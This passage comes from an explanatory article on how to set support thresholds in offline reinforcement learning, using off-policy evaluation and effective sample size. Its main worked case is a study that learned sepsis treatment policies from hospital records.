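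The formulas can still help an engineer adjust a threshold that already works. Wienhöft and colleagues started with a tuned value of N∧, calculated the loss the original formula allowed, and found the lower thresholds that gave the same limit under their own bounds. In the 25-square grid with δ = 0.1, a threshold of 20 becomes 11 under the first of these bounds. With their lowest thresholds, the new policies began to improve on the old one with about half the data SPIBB had needed.

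No comparable formula gives a value for τ. To find the best threshold from Kumar's bound for masks, an engineer would have to know the size of both sources of loss. The break-even calculation in the five-action example likewise requires knowing how reliable the estimates are.

### Setting the joint filter

Liu and colleagues offer practical rules for b, the cut-off that their joint filter applies to the frequency of each state-action pair. When the states are discrete, they suggest

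b = n₀ / n

where n is the total number of records and n₀ is the number that an engineer thinks a reliable estimate requires. In the combination-lock problem they used n₀ = 10. On CartPole, where they had 10,000 records, they tried cut-offs of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.005, which correspond to 1, 10 and 50 records. The higher cut-offs worked better when the recorded behaviour was less random.

The engineer still has to choose n₀, but a number of records is easier to relate to the task than a ratio of probabilities. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of their average is 1.6 with ten records and 0.5 with 100. Ten records might be enough to recognise a treatment that is better by 7, but not one better by 1. Even a sensible n₀ is therefore a compromise, because smaller gains need more records to detect.

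The same reasoning can set a separate τ for each state. If a state appears n_s times in the records and its likeliest action has a probability of m, then an action with N records has a ratio of about

τ = N / (m · n_s)

With N = 10 and m = 0.5, this gives a threshold of 0.5 for a state with 40 visits, 0.1 for 200 visits and 0.001 for 20,000. With fewer than 20 visits, the threshold exceeds 1 and no action qualifies. A fixed τ of 0.3 corresponds to ten records only if the state has about 67 visits, so it is too lenient for rarer states and too strict for more common ones. This version of the rule is a count threshold, so it has the same difficulty when states almost never repeat.

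For continuous states, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the density of the data and placing the cut-off at a chosen percentile, such as the 2nd percentile they used for Hopper. The filter then doesn't depend on the units of the density estimate, but it always excludes the same share of the recorded states. A cut-off at the 2nd percentile excludes 2% of them even if coverage is good everywhere, and if 30% have too little data around them, it misses most of those.

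They also recommend checking, after training, how often the new policy's action passes the filter in the recorded states. If the share is too low, the filter has excluded too much, and the engineer should lower b and train again. The check can't detect a filter that excludes too little, because at b = 0 every action passes and the share is 100%.

### Evaluating a policy from someone else's decisions

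With a simulator, an engineer can run a policy trained at each threshold and see which does best. A hospital can't do this with patients, so researchers rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from records of another's decisions. A common method is weighted importance sampling. For each decision in a patient's record, it calculates

new policy's probability of the recorded action / clinicians' probability of that action

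Each patient is weighted by the product of these ratios over the whole stay, and the policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen therefore count for more.

The estimate is unreliable if a few patients have most of the weight. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

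If four patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 4. If their weights are 8, 1, 1 and 0, it is 100/66, or about 1.5. Suppose, in the second case, that survival counts as 100 and death as 0, and that only the patient with a weight of 8 and one of the patients with a weight of 1 survived. The estimated value is 90. If the patient with a weight of 8 had died, the estimate would be 10.

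The effective sample size falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a policy always recommends one treatment in each state, and clinicians chose that treatment with probability p at each of 18 decisions. Only patients who received the recommended treatment at all 18 decisions have any weight. Among 2,894 patients, about 434 would meet this condition if p were 0.9, 52 if it were 0.8, and probably none if it were 0.6. Laroche and colleagues note that the amount of data such methods need can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

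A mask is useful even apart from extrapolation error, because it keeps the policy closer to decisions that the hospital's records can help to evaluate. Even if the value function were exactly right about a rare treatment, the hospital could not confirm this from its records, because too few patients received the treatment. The treatment might still work well, and a clinical trial could show this.

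A mask doesn't guarantee a large effective sample size. If the most likely treatment has a probability of 0.6, a threshold of 0.3 permits any treatment with a probability above 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6), and a policy that repeatedly chose such treatments would soon match no patients. To keep the effective sample size large, the policy also has to agree with the usual choice in most states, which is more likely if the threshold is high enough to leave only one option in many states.

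### Thresholds for treating sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has become a standard test for these methods. According to Sun and Tang, most studies follow the design of the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018. This design divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps, and the actions are doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

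*Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) used this design with the records of 19,287 patients. The records cover at most 72 hours per patient, so they contain no more than about 350,000 decisions. In the 100-state example, the tighter SPIBB bound would require about 60 times as many decisions for a single state-action pair, so the dataset was too small for a threshold with a meaningful guarantee.

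The researchers chose the threshold by off-policy evaluation instead. Each policy received a reward of 100 if the patient survived for 48 hours and 0 otherwise, so its value is a survival rate in per cent. They saved a candidate policy after every 100 training steps, estimated its value on a separate group of patients, and rejected candidates with an effective sample size below 200. They compared ordinary BCQ with a new version that estimates the effects of fluids and vasopressors separately and adds them. For both methods, the remaining candidate with the highest estimated value had τ = 0.5.

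On a further 2,894 patients, the new version had an estimated survival rate of 91.6%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 90.3% for the clinicians. This difference is too small to show that the new version was better. The effective sample size was 178, so the estimate was about as uncertain as one from 178 equally weighted patients.

The minimum effective sample size of 200 helps to decide τ, because a loose threshold allows policies that fall below this minimum, and the procedure rejects them however well they might perform. The researchers took the figure from earlier work and also tried others. Like 0.3, it is a convention, but its meaning is clearer because it limits how uncertain an acceptable estimate can be. It also lets policies depart further from usual practice as data accumulate, since with ten times as many patients the same policy would have an effective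 sample size about ten times as large.

Choosing the best of many estimates creates another optimizer's curse. If the estimates for 100 equally good policies had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average. Policies saved at successive steps of one training run have similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller. Testing the selected policy on new patients removes this bias from the reported result, but the chosen threshold may still not be the best one.

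The selected policies stayed close to standard practice, matching the clinicians' recorded choices about 62% of the time, compared with an average agreement of 57% among clinicians. The ordinary version of BCQ almost never recommended more than 500 millilitres of fluid in four hours, although clinicians often give larger doses to critically ill patients. A threshold of 0.5 may have contributed, since it rules out any dose less than half as likely as the most likely one. It can't be the whole explanation, because the new version had the same threshold and recommended large doses more often. The researchers suspect that ordinary BCQ handled these doses poorly because the patients who received them differed so much from one another.

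The evaluation in Sun and Tang's study also depends on other choices. To keep the weights from falling to zero, they evaluated a softened policy, which follows the learned policy 90% of the time and imitates the clinicians otherwise. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment with a probability of 0.6, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1.6 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. The softened policy isn't quite the one a hospital would use, because over 20 decisions there is an 88% chance that at least one comes from the imitation model.

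Shorter time steps make the evaluation harder because there are more ratios to multiply. An 80-hour record contains 20 decisions at four-hour steps and 80 at one-hour steps. Sun and Tang capped each weight at 1.438^H, where H is the number of decisions. The cap is about 1,400 for 20 decisions but about 4 trillion for 80, so it limits extreme weights much less when there are more decisions. Their finding that one- and two-hour steps worked best with a fixed cloned policy relies on weights capped this way.

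The evaluation also depends on the cloned policy, because its probabilities are in the denominators of the weights. Sun and Tang estimated these probabilities from similar recorded cases, because a neural network led to low effective sample sizes. If the same clone is used for both the mask and the evaluation, one mistake can affect both. For example, if the clone overestimates the probability of a rare treatment, the mask may permit that treatment, and the evaluation will give too little weight to the patients who received it. A bad result among those patients then has less effect on the estimate. Sun and Tang reduced this risk by fitting a separate model to the test patients, although a shared weakness of the method could still affect every model.

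Some errors would remain with any threshold. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment. Clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die, so aggressive treatment appears more harmful than it is. If the recorded state doesn't fully capture how ill patients were, a count threshold can't remove this bias, because many records can give a precise but wrong estimate. Importance sampling has the same weakness.

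### Leaving the choice to users or trials

Instead of applying a single threshold, a system can show the user what each level of caution would permit. The system that Liu, Greenstein and colleagues developed presents several treatment options, estimates its confidence in them, and marks those that rarely appear in the data. With 200 records in the five-action example, such a system could offer action B with an estimated value of 5 and about 60 records, D with 7 and about 14 records, and E with 12 and about two. A physician may know why colleagues avoid E, information that is unavailable to the mask and the value function, but may also give too much weight to E's high estimated value.

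Changing τ while the program is running can make the learned values wrong, because they depend on the τ used in training. In the five-action example, training with τ = 0.01 gives the preceding action a target of 11.88. If the user then raises τ to 0.3, that action is worth only 4.95, because the program will now choose B. The program may therefore go out of its way to reach a state whose highest-valued action the user has forbidden. An engineer could avoid this by making τ an input to the value function and training it on many values of τ, using the matching mask to compute each target. The user could then choose any τ in the range without retraining, but would still need some basis for the choice.

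Where mistakes do little harm, real trials can provide a basis for choosing the threshold. If responses are independent, about 175 recommendations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, the gain that the mask brought to ordinary Q-learning in the recommendation tests. An online shop could make that many recommendations quickly and compare several thresholds.

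In medicine, the differences are smaller and the trials more costly. Detecting a rise in survival from 90.3% to 91.6%, the estimated gain in the sepsis study, would take about 7,300 patients in each of two groups. Comparing eight thresholds with groups of that size would take about 58,000 patients, three times as many as in the original records. A trial could reveal a serious harm much sooner. Detecting a fall in survival from 90% to 80% would take about 200 patients per group, but by then about 20 more patients would have died than under usual care.
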